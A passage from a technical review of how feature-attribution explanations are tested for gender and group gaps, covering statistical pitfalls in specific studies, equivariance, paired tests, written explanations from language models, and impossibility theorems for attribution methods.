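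The same calculation shows that all seven metrics change direction for this combination of model, method and dataset. Depending on the random seed used to train GPT-2, a developer might conclude that gradient explanations are worse for men or that they are worse for women, and either result would be statistically significant.

Other gaps are stable across runs. With TinyBERT and SHAP on the same data, the comprehensiveness gap was significant in four runs, with an average effect size of −1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The number of significant runs does not distinguish this case from the GPT-2 case, so users of the pipeline should train several models and record the direction of the gap for each.

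Some effect sizes are too large to interpret on their own. One of FairBERTa's average effect sizes on GECO-ALL is 17.86, with a standard deviation of 31.01. Cohen's d can become this large when scores within each group hardly vary. For example, if female sentences averaged 0.50 and male sentences 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in both groups, d would be 10. The team's box plots show the raw scores, which are a better guide to whether such a gap matters.

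The five runs on Stereotypes also seem to contain repeats. For TinyBERT and FairBERTa, every metric except sensitivity was significant in either all five runs or none, and the effect sizes did not vary between runs. For BERT and GPT-2, the number of significant runs on these metrics was always 0, 2, 3 or 5, as expected if two distinct results occurred, one twice and the other three times. Some runs probably used the same random seed. If so, five significant runs out of five on this dataset can represent a single observation.

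### Mislabelled columns and mirrored scores

The paper reports counts of significant runs for GECO in its main table and again, with effect sizes, in an appendix. The counts in columns with the same name do not match. For BERT and the gradient on GECO-ALL, the main table lists five significant runs for soft sufficiency and none for sparsity, while the appendix lists none for soft sufficiency and five for sparsity.

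The two tables agree if the appendix columns are mislabeled and actually show, in order, comprehensiveness, concentration, soft sufficiency, sparsity, sensitivity, sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. This order also fits the team's description of which gender scored higher on which metric. Comprehensiveness comes first in both orders, so the mislabeling would not affect the comprehensiveness figures for GPT-2 and TinyBERT.

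With the columns in this order, the gaps for the two soft metrics are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. The figures are effect sizes for the gradient on GECO-ALL.

| Model | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 | −0.61 |
| TinyBERT | 3.47 | −3.37 |
| RoBERTa | 3.66 | −3.36 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Soft comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the software mostly erases the high-scoring tokens. Soft sufficiency is 1 minus the drop when it mostly keeps them. For the first three models, both columns therefore show that the probability fell further for female sentences. This happened whether the software mostly erased the high-scoring tokens or the low-scoring ones, so the gap probably has more to do with how the models respond to erased text than with the explanations.

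The other five methods have similar mirrored values, so one difference in the model's behaviour can appear as up to twelve significant gaps per run, from two metrics for each of six methods. All 300 soft-metric tests on GECO-SUBJ were significant, but they amount to far fewer than 300 independent findings.

Readers could also misread the direction of these gaps. Dhaini and colleagues write that lower soft sufficiency is better, but by the formula in their appendix, higher is better, because a higher value means that the tokens the explanation favours preserve the prediction. BERT's explanations are better for female sentences on both soft metrics under the written description, but better for male sentences on soft sufficiency under the formula. The number of significant gaps is the same either way.

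### What GECO's known answers add

Wilming and colleagues designed GECO as a known-answer test. The altered words are the only ones related to the label, so a correct explanation should put its importance on them. The score, called mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on the altered words. In "He loves his dog", with "He" and "his" as the altered words, attributions of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a mass accuracy of 0.8. An explanation that gave "He" 0.8 and "his" nothing would score the same. Wilming and colleagues chose this deliberately because a model may need only one of the two words.

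The team compared several versions of BERT that differed in how much of the network was trained on GECO. They kept the original token embeddings in some versions and trained them further or from scratch in others. They also trained a small network, with a single attention layer, on GECO alone.

Integrated Gradients did best of the attribution methods on all versions of BERT, followed by LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. KernelSHAP ranked lower, perhaps because the team used Captum's low default of 25 model runs. On GECO-SUBJ, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on the altered words. None of them matched a simple baseline that scores words by their correlation with the label, without using the model.

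Mass accuracy was higher when Wilming and colleagues retrained BERT's embeddings, and for almost all methods it was higher still on the small network. They conclude that gender bias from pre-training, stored mainly in the embeddings, makes explanations less correct. They aimed to compare models of similar accuracy, and on GECO-ALL the trained versions of BERT were all between 98.7% and 99.8% accurate.

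The evidence for gender bias as the cause is less direct. BERT's mass accuracy on GECO-ALL was lower when the team trained its attention layers as well as its embeddings, although more training on balanced sentences should have removed more of the bias. This may be because trained attention layers move information about gender from "she" to other positions in the sentence, and a faithful explanation might then assign importance to those positions. The small network differs from BERT in size as well as in training, so its results can't isolate the effect of pre-training. Dhaini and colleagues had a better control because they trained the same architectures from scratch.

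GECO's answer key also describes the data rather than the model. In "She takes her to a hospital", a model has to use word order to tell the subject from the object, so an attribution to "takes" may be faithful even though mass accuracy counts it as an error.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wilming and colleagues compared average correctness between training stages. Their "explanation bias" is the change in mass accuracy relative to the untrained BERT. Dhaini and colleagues compared female and male sentences, but with metrics that do not use the known answers. Combining the two approaches would be straightforward because GECO's files mark the altered words and give both versions of a sentence the same number. If mass accuracy were equal for both genders but comprehensiveness differed, the gap would more likely come from the metric or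 the model's response to missing words than from the explanations.

### Using the pipeline on a neutral task

Dhaini and colleagues have released their code and data and recommend the pipeline to practitioners for finding "potential failure modes" of explanation methods. They advise treating a gap as a warning sign when the task should be gender-neutral. This would be a group-invariance test, but none of their four datasets is neutral. Gender is the label in two, determines the label within each pair in the third, and influences the label somewhat in the fourth. Their results therefore do not show how often the pipeline would flag a gap on a neutral task.

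A developer could test whether explanation quality differs by gender using a classifier that judges restaurant reviews and sentences such as "She said the food was cold" and "He said the food was cold". The developer would first compare the model's probabilities for the two versions. If these differ, the model itself responds to gender, and a gap in the explanation scores may only reflect that. If the probabilities are the same and the explanation scores still differ in one direction across several trained models, the gap is worth investigating.

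Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, offer a way to examine such a gap further. They measured whether attribution methods prefer certain words (lexical bias) or certain positions in a sentence (position bias), and found that models with a high score on one type of bias tended to have a low score on the other. Swapping "she" for "he" keeps the position fixed, so position bias should affect both versions equally, but lexical bias could favour one of them.

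Others have since moved from attribution scores to explanations that language models write themselves. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model justifies its decisions equally well for different groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared which features the explanations mentioned and how positive they sounded. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 34 significant group differences in the features mentioned and 6 in tone. In one comparison from their relabelling check on the German Credit data, explanations for women relabelled as men had an average tone score of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men, which again suggests that characteristics other than the label contributed to the difference.

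## What a difference between groups shows

Dhaini and colleagues concluded that attribution methods contribute to the gap in explanation quality between female and male sentences. A gap supports that conclusion only if the data, the model and the metric all treat the two groups alike, because any of them could otherwise have caused it. These conditions are hard to meet, and a large gap can appear even when the explanations are perfectly correct.

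### When explanations should match

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, define what it means for explanations of two versions of an input to agree. They start from a model that is invariant under a transformation g, which means that g never changes its output: f(g·x) = f(x). An explanation e of such a model can have one of two matching properties:

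invariance: e(g·x) = e(x)

equivariance: e(g·x) = g·e(x)

Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a classifier that detects abnormal heartbeats wherever they occur in an electrocardiogram. If the recording shifts by one second, a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should stay the same (invariance), while a heat map over the recording should also shift by one second (equivariance). Attribution methods score the parts of an input, so equivariance is the right requirement for them. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure it as the average cosine similarity, over all the transformations, between the explanation of the transformed input, e(g·x), and the transformed explanation of the original input, g·e(x). A perfect score is 1.

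They tested shifts, rotations, reflections and reorderings, but the definition extends to gender. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews ignores gender, and a method explains its output for "She said the food was cold" by giving "She" a score of 0.1 and "cold" a score of 0.7. An equivariant method will also give "He" 0.1 and "cold" 0.7 in "He said the food was cold."

Attributions can fail to be equivariant even when the model is exactly invariant. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, this happened with Gradient SHAP and feature permutation because both use random baselines. Their guarantee of equivariance holds only if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. A gender swap leaves a row of blank tokens unchanged, but it alters a training sentence that contains "he".

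Gradients can also differ between two inputs that have the same output. As one image network trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant under rotations and reflections, but its gradients lost their equivariance. Similarly, a classifier that gives both versions of a sentence a probability of 0.90 may still have different gradients for them, in which case the gradient scores would differ by gender and still be correct.

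Apart from sampling noise, a group gap cannot occur if four conditions hold:

- The data contain two versions of each input that differ only in the group and are equally ordinary. "He gave birth in March" fails this condition, because a model may respond erratically to such an unusual sentence.
- The model responds equally to both versions, including when words are missing.
- The method gives both versions matching scores.
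- The metric rates matching explanations equally.

A gap therefore proves that at least one condition has failed. To blame the method, a tester has to show that the other three hold. Comparisons of real women and men usually fail the first condition, and simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues showed that missing training data alone can cause a gap.

The second condition is easy to overlook because testers usually compare predictions only for complete sentences. Suppose the restaurant classifier gives both versions a probability of 0.90 of being negative. Removing "cold" lowers the probability to 0.40 for the female version and 0.50 for the male one, so comprehensiveness is 0.50 and 0.40 respectively, although both explanations correctly rank "cold" first.

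The fourth condition can fail because of how a model splits words into tokens. If "actor" is one token and "actress" is two, an explanation that divides a total of 0.6 evenly among the word's tokens has one score of 0.6 in the male version and two scores of 0.3 in the female version. With a threshold of 0.2, sparsity is 1 for the male version and 2 for the female version.

### A correct explanation with a large gap

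The counterexample and the identity below are this reference's own. Suppose a classifier labels sentences as female or male, and its logit for "female" is

4 · [“she” present] − 2

where the bracket is 1 if the sentence contains "she" and 0 otherwise. A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a logit of −2 to 0.12. The classifier has learned to look for "she" and to answer "male" whenever it is absent, so it ignores the word "he".

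| | "She left early" | "He left early" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the full sentence | Female, 0.88 | Male, 0.88 |
| Probability of that label without the gendered word | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.76 | 0 |

With a blank baseline, the correct explanation gives "she" a contribution of 0.76 and every word of the male sentence a contribution of zero. No other explanation of the male sentence would score better, because removing any of its words leaves the probability at 0.88. The gap of 0.76 is therefore entirely due to the model. The classifier's accuracy and confidence are the same for both genders, so comparing them would not reveal the cause. Sufficiency also shows no gap, because the probability remains 0.88 when only "she" or only "he" is left.

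Making the explanations equal would not help. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging an explanation over all transformed versions of the input makes it invariant, but they recommend this only for models that are invariant too. Here the average would give "she" and "he" 0.38 each, which is wrong for both. The comprehensiveness gap would still be 0.76, because the metric uses only the ranking and the same words would rank first.

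The example is a case of a general rule for pairs that become identical once the gendered words are gone. Let c_F be the probability of "female" for the female version, c_M the probability of "male" for the male version, and p the probability of "female" for the neutral sentence that remains. If the classifier labels both versions correctly, then

comprehensiveness of the female version = c_F − p

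comprehensiveness of the male version = c_M − (1 − p)

gap (female minus male) = (c_F − c_M) − (2p − 1)

In the example, the confidence gap is 0 and 2p − 1 is −0.76, which gives 0.76. The formula does not include the attribution scores, so once a method has ranked the gendered words at the top for both versions, the gap depends only on the model.

GECO meets the condition on the pairs, so its training data do not determine p. A model can classify every sentence correctly whether it answers "female" or "male" when no gendered word is present. If one training run ends with p = 0.3 and another with p = 0.7, equal confidence gives gaps of +0.4 and −0.4. This could explain why, in the tests by Dhaini and colleagues, the favoured gender sometimes changed between runs and depended more on the model than on the attribution method.

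The identity covers any removal step that leaves the same text in both versions. The step may also remove neutral words, provided they are the same ones, and p then refers to whatever remains. It does not cover:

- steps that leave a gendered word behind, such as "her" after the removal of "she";
- steps that remove different neutral words from the two versions;
- soft comprehensiveness, which erases tokens only partly;
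- sufficiency, which keeps the top-ranked words.

When a tool such as ferret averages over ten cut-offs, the identity applies separately to each cut-off that meets the condition, with its own value of p. If the tool removes every token at the 100% cut-off, both versions are empty, so the condition holds whatever the explanation was. Some text may remain at that cut-off in ferret, because it first excludes tokens with negative scores from removal.

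In the Stereotypes dataset, the two versions of a pair also have opposite labels, so the same formula holds with p as the probability of the female version's label. If some of the stereotypes concern women and others men, favouring "yes" will raise the gap in some pairs and lower it in others, whereas favouring "female" on GECO shifts the gap in the same direction in every pair. This may be partly why gaps were less common on Stereotypes.

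For a task that has nothing to do with gender, both versions should get the same label. If q is the probability of that label for the neutral text, the gap is

(c_F − q) − (c_M − q) = c_F − c_M

The neutral prediction cancels out, so a group-invariance test is easier to interpret on restaurant reviews than on GECO. At steps that leave identical text, any gap between groups must be a difference in confidence, which the tester can measure directly. Any other gap must come from steps where the remaining texts differ.

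### Designing a group-invariance test

A tester should compare the model's probabilities for the two complete versions and also record them for the text left after each removal step. The probabilities after removal show how much of a gap the model would produce with any explanation that ranks the same words first. Scoring random word rankings in the same way is also useful, because if they show a similar gap, the method under test is unlikely to be the cause.

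The significance test should keep each sentence together with its swapped version. Dhaini and colleagues chose the unpaired Mann-Whitney test because it works for groups of different sizes, which they needed for COMPAS but not for the paired datasets. A simple paired alternative is a sign-flip test:

1. Subtract the male score from the female score in each pair.
2. Compute the average difference.
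3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and recompute the average, many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original.

In the earlier example with four pairs, every female version scores 0.02 higher. Only 2 of the 16 possible sign patterns are as extreme, so p is 0.125. With six such pairs, p is 2/64, or about 0.03. With hundreds of pairs, tiny differences become statistically significant, so the tester should decide in advance how large a difference matters, in the metric's units.

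The number of tests matters too. Six attribution methods and seven metrics give 42 tests for a single model. Even if there were no real gaps, 42 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 88% of the time. False alarms would therefore be routine on a neutral task, though they would not account for the large share of significant results that Dhaini and colleagues found.

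The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results a tester reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · 0.05

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. For the p-values 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Three results pass, compared with four without the correction.

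The tester should also report whether the direction of the gap agrees across models trained from different random seeds. If the direction were random, five models would all agree one time in sixteen (6.25%), so complete agreement is significant at the 5% level only with six or more models.

A symmetrised model is the most direct control. It averages the original model's answers for the two versions, so it treats them alike by construction. For a neutral task, it is

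f_sym(x) = ½ · [f(x) + f(swap(x))]

where swap(x) is the same text with the gendered words exchanged. When gender is the label, the second term has to be the probability of the opposite label:

P_sym(female | x) = ½ · [P(female | x) + P(male | swap(x))]

For the "she" classifier, the symmetrised model gives both versions a confidence of 0.88 and the neutral sentence a probability of 0.50. Comprehensiveness is 0.38 for both versions, so the gap disappears. If a gap remains in such a test, the model is not the cause, and the tester can examine the method and the metric.

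This control is easy to use with LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which need only the model's outputs. For gradient methods, the software has to pass gradients through both copies of the sentence and combine the scores for "she" and "he". A method that passes this control may still fail on the original model. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that a method can be equivariant on an exactly invariant model but not on one that is only approximately invariant.

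### Matching real people

Tables of real people have no swapped versions, and changing only the gender column can create people who are unlike anyone in the data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, instead look for similar people in the two groups and compare their attributions. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose 50 people at random from the first group, and find the most similar person in the second group for each, using the Euclidean distance between their features.
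2. Do the same in the other direction, which gives 100 pairs.
3. Explain the model's prediction for everyone with SHAP.
4. Measure how much the two sets of attributions differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Shuffle the group labels repeatedly to see how often chance alone produces an MMD at least as large. This share is the p-value.

The MMD compares the similarity of explanations within groups with their similarity between groups. In its usual squared form, it is

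MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups)

Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less. They trained small neural networks on one synthetic and eight real datasets and averaged the p-values over ten runs. For models they had built to be unfair, the averages ranged from 0.000 to 0.012. For models trained only on features with little connection to the group, the average was above 0.9 on every dataset except German Credit, where it was 0.525.

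The result for the unfair models is partly circular. The team confirmed that each model was unfair by checking that SHAP scored the group column in opposite directions for the two groups, and the test then detected a difference in SHAP scores. A second experiment is more convincing because the team used logistic regressions and set the weight on the group column by hand. The p-value fell steadily as that weight increased.

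The team attributes the low value for German Credit to poor matches, since the test set had only 200 people. When they searched all 1,000 people instead, the average distance between partners fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the p-value rose to 0.708. They recommend drawing matches from at least 1,000 people, or generating artificial partners if the data are too sparse.

The p-values close to 1 suggest another problem. If the groups were equal and the test well calibrated, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Matching makes the two groups more alike than random samples would be, but shuffling all the labels breaks up the pairs, so almost every shuffle gives a larger MMD than the original data. The test is therefore too cautious and may miss small differences. Exchanging labels only within pairs, as in the sign-flip test, would avoid this.

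Wang and colleagues also report that SHAP, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave nearly the same results. But they compared the methods on logistic regressions, where these methods tend to agree, so the choice of method could matter more for neural networks.

They interpret a difference between groups in the opposite way to Dhaini and colleagues. They treat SHAP as an accurate account of how the model decides, so they take the difference as evidence of a problem with the model. This would be right for the "she" classifier, which uses one gendered word and ignores the other, but wrong if SHAP described the model well for one group and badly for the other. Matching people does not show which case applies.

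The comparison can still be worth making. An ordinary network trained on COMPAS predicted reoffending at rates that differed by 24 percentage points between African-American and other defendants, but its attributions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.619). Similar people apparently got similar explanations, so the gap in predictions may come mainly from differences in the groups' other features.

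### Explanations that language models write

Two studies from 2026 compared written explanations between groups, using very different statistical designs. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, from May, used 80 descriptions of decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each description had two versions that differed only in a cue to the person's group, usually a name. Each of five language models had to justify the same stated decision for both people, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

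The study compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level, and found significant differences on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But it tested whether the absolute differences were greater than zero, and absolute differences can never be negative. With 400 nonzero differences, this test returns a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷ however small the differences are. The result therefore shows only that changing the name usually changes the text.

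A useful control would be to swap two names from the same group, such as two names typical of white men. If that changed the length by as much as the study's average of 30 words, group membership would explain little of the difference.

The signed differences are more informative because they show whether one group consistently gets more or less. Of 25 such comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. Explanations for women averaged 17 words longer than those for men and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and were harder to read. The difference in reasons between Muslims and Christians had a p-value of 0.032, which would not remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 25 comparisons.

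The largest differences in length came from Qwen3 32B, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. A fault in the test may have caused this. The study limited output to 512 tokens and then deleted the notes that Qwen3 can write before its answer, so long notes could have used up the limit before the model finished its explanation.

The study also tested two instructions, one to ignore personal characteristics and one to treat everyone equally. Neither significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging, but both greatly reduced the differences in how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision, which the study uses as a stand-in for faithfulness. The study acknowledges that this could mean the explanations became equally specific or equally generic.

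In November, Van den Bulck and colleagues compared what each text stated about the values, directions and order of the top three features with the SHAP scores in its prompt. They extracted these statements with another language model, which made no errors in 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand. They also verified the extractions behind every significant result.

Each prompt had three versions: one that stated the person's gender, age or other protected attribute, one that left it out, and one that replaced it with another value. Five comparisons of the resulting texts separate the effect of the attribute from that of everything else in the person's record. The last column shows how the 19 significant faithfulness results are divided among these comparisons.

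| Comparison | What it isolates | Faithfulness results |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, attribute stated | Whether a gap exists at all | 4 |
| Two groups, attribute left out | Effect of the other features | 4 |
| Same people, attribute stated or left out | Effect of disclosing the attribute | 6 |
| Same people, attribute true or replaced | Effect of the attribute's value | 1 |
| Different people, same attribute stated | Effect of the other features when an attribute is visible | 4 |

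Only eight of the 19 compare two groups under the same kind of prompt. GPT-4o mini accounts for 11 of the 19, Ministral 14B for five and Mistral Large for three. Thirteen come from the survey of Saudi employees, four from German Credit and two from the data on school students. None come from the law-school data, or from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

The most common mistake, which made up 86% of the errors about direction, was to present a feature that helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this for more than half of the helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

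Some people's records made this mistake more likely. For a third of the school students, all three top features counted in the student's favour, and two of the models invented risks to justify the decision. Among students in poor health, 44% had records like this, compared with 25% of the others. When the prompt left out health, Ministral 14B got the direction right for 56% of features for students in poor health and 75% for the others.

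Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt doesn't prevent gaps between groups, and it sometimes made the errors worse. GPT-4o mini stated 96% of feature values correctly for female employees when the prompt included their gender and other protected attributes, but 84% when it left them out.

This design best meets the conditions for attributing errors to the explainer. The prompt contained the correct values, directions and order, so any error about them came from the language model that wrote the text. But these errors mostly resulted from people's other features, as with the relabelled Saudi employees, rather than from group membership itself.

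The attribute had a more direct effect on the content and tone of the explanations. In 38% of explanations for non-white law-school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that gender and race had played no part, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The statements also took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 15% of the less important features when the prompt stated their race, and 28% when it did not.

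GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls in the school data, with average tone scores of 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls on a scale from −1 to 1. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the label must have caused the drop.

Van den Bulck and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately to many small batches of tests. The comparison of groups with the attribute stated has up to 110 batches, one for each combination of dataset, language model, attribute and type of metric. If there were no real differences, up to five or six batches would be expected to contain a false positive, and nine contained a significant result. The findings about work experience, health and disclaimers are unlikely to be chance, because they recur across several comparisons and have an identified cause. The evidence is weaker for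 the six faithfulness results that the researchers could not explain.

The combination of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 with the protected attributes left out was the only one that produced no significant difference between groups on any measure. But with about 50 people in each group, the test would usually miss a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy.

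## What mathematics rules out

Researchers have proved that certain conclusions do not follow from an attribution, or from a test of one, however carefully someone computes it. Fixing bugs, raising the sample count or choosing a better baseline does not remove these limits.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither inference is reliable with Integrated Gradients or the common version of SHAP.

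Three models that score a loan applicant by income alone illustrate the problem. The applicant's income is 4 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Score for income x | At 0 | At 4 | At 5 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 4 | 5 | +4 |
| B | 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 3) | 0 | 4 | 2 | +4 |
| C | 3 + \|x − 3\| | 6 | 4 | 5 | −2 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the difference in output from the baseline, f(4) − f(0). Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a pay rise to 5 improves the applicant's score under A and lowers it under B. Model C responds to the pay rise exactly as A does, but its attribution is negative. All three attributions correctly compare the applicant with someone who has no income, but they don't show what a pay rise would do.

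The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness, measured from the average output over the baseline cases.
- The method is linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- Part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. When the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
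- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, for any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution, the class contains a model that has both. The proof constructs this model much as the table does, by fixing the curve near the applicant and adjusting the slope elsewhere until the average output over the baseline has the required value.

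Suppose a user has a rule for turning attributions into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". The rule receives +4 for both A and B, so it answers "rising" with the same probability p for both. It is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. In general,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the chance of a correct verdict on a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of a correct verdict on a falling one, each for the worst-case model of its kind. The specificity and sensitivity of a coin toss also add up to 1.

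Bilodeau and colleagues cite as an example a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it concerns features that vary over a range and a criterion is either applied or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion's effects can cancel out. If applying a criterion raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 when a second criterion is not applied and lowers it by 0.1 when the second is applied, its Shapley value is exactly zero.

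### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case in a large class of models, and ordinary training may rarely produce models like B. The worst case matters more when a supplier wants its model to pass an audit, because researchers have built models whose explanations mislead an auditor.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. One is a proof about the curves f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models, but their proof also assumes that the baseline values average zero, which they leave out of the statement. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. The result therefore shows that the error rate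 can be high, but it does not set a minimum for simple models in general.

The other evidence comes from experiments in which the team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

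The results on direction depend partly on the team's decision to treat a higher attribution as evidence that the feature should increase. For a linear model with weight w, Integrated Gradients returns w · (x − x′), which is negative when x is below the baseline x′, even if w is positive. If the baseline is the average case, about half of all values fall below it, so this interpretation would do no better than chance even on a linear model. Dividing the attribution by x − x′ would recover the weight exactly. The sign problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the team used each feature's minimum as the baseline. The theorem doesn't depend on this choice, because it covers every rule for interpreting the scores.

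### Asking the model directly

The theorem leaves several options open. For linear models, attributions determine the effect of a change. The plain gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes, though how small depends on the model. At an income of 4, the gradient is 1 for models A and C and −2 for B, which is correct in each case.

For larger changes, a developer can make the change and run the model again. One query, at an income of 5, settles the loan example. To cover a whole range of changes, the developer needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the question is whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can shift the output by 0.01. Three queries are enough, one in the middle of each third of the range. Every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a query, so if the output shifted by 0.01 anywhere, the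 nearest query would also show a shift.

The number of queries needed grows quickly as more features can change together. The same grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points for ten features and about 3.5 billion for 20. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect a shift with ten features more than 90% of the time. Their formula assumes that the region where the output shifts lies well inside the range. If that region is in a corner, each random query is about a thousand times less likely to hit it. Developers also rarely know how steeply a trained network's output can change, so direct queries are most dependable for narrow questions about one or two features.

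Even in a linear model, a feature can have a large attribution without any statistical relationship to the outcome, although people commonly infer one. The earlier model that subtracts a column of pure noise is an example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods for which researchers have proved this, including Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The list also includes pixel-flipping, a removal test, so such a test would not necessarily expose the problem.

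### Useful advice cannot always be stable

An explanation provides recourse if it tells someone, such as a rejected applicant, what to change to get a different decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point in a direction in which the person can reach a good enough outcome, whenever such a direction exists. It is robust if its scores change continuously, so that people with almost identical data get almost identical explanations. The result covers all attribution methods, including the gradient and LIME, which the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover.

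The main example is the model f(x) = x². Suppose a person needs to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Someone at x = 1 has to move right, so their attribution must be positive. Someone at x = −1 has to move left, so theirs must be negative. Everyone in between can succeed by moving in at least one direction, so none of them may get a zero. No continuous attribution can meet all these requirements, because it would have to pass through zero somewhere between x = −1 and x = 1.

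SmoothGrad's explanation for this model is 2x, which is continuous and fails only at x = 0. A method that gives everyone useful advice has to jump somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. Fokkema and colleagues point out that a jump affects more than a single point, because everyone close to it has a near neighbour who gets a very different explanation.

Another test used a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two were equally bright, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME, with the person and background marked by hand, gave every pixel a large positive score, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one. None of these maps would have helped the user, because brightening or darkening the whole picture does not change the contrast. The user could have fixed the picture by lightening or darkening only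 the background.

Usefulness and stability scores conflict on some models. For f(x) = x², an explanation of −1 for negative x and +1 otherwise gives everyone useful advice. Its max-sensitivity with a radius of 0.1 is 2 (a poor score) for people close to zero and 0 for everyone else. An explanation of +1 for everyone scores a perfect 0 throughout, but it misleads anyone below −0.75. If few test cases lie there, a pipeline that averages usefulness and stability into one grade could rank the constant explanation first. It is better to report the scores separately and check whether the unstable cases are ones with two equally good options.

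The conflict does not arise for linear classifiers when the goal is to reach a preferred class, or for other classifiers whose set of acceptable inputs is convex, because each person then has a single nearest acceptable point. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest listing all the directions that would work instead of choosing one. The theorem covers only advice about changing an outcome, so it does not prove that stability conflicts with other goals, such as high comprehensiveness.

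### Models that a test cannot tell apart

Every pipeline runs the model on a limited number of inputs, so two models that give the same answers on those inputs get the same score, even if they differ on other inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this for software that classifies records of network traffic as harmless or malicious.

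The proof follows a test step by step. Given the same input and random numbers, the test makes the same first query to both models. If their outputs match, it makes the same second query, and so on until it returns the same explanation for both. The same argument applies to metrics that run the model again afterwards.

Network records are also constrained by rules. For example, certain flags can be set only on connections that use TCP, one of the internet's main protocols. One model might raise an alarm whenever such a flag is set, and another only when the flag is set on a TCP connection.

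| TCP | Flag | Possible in real traffic? | Alarm: flag | Alarm: flag × TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

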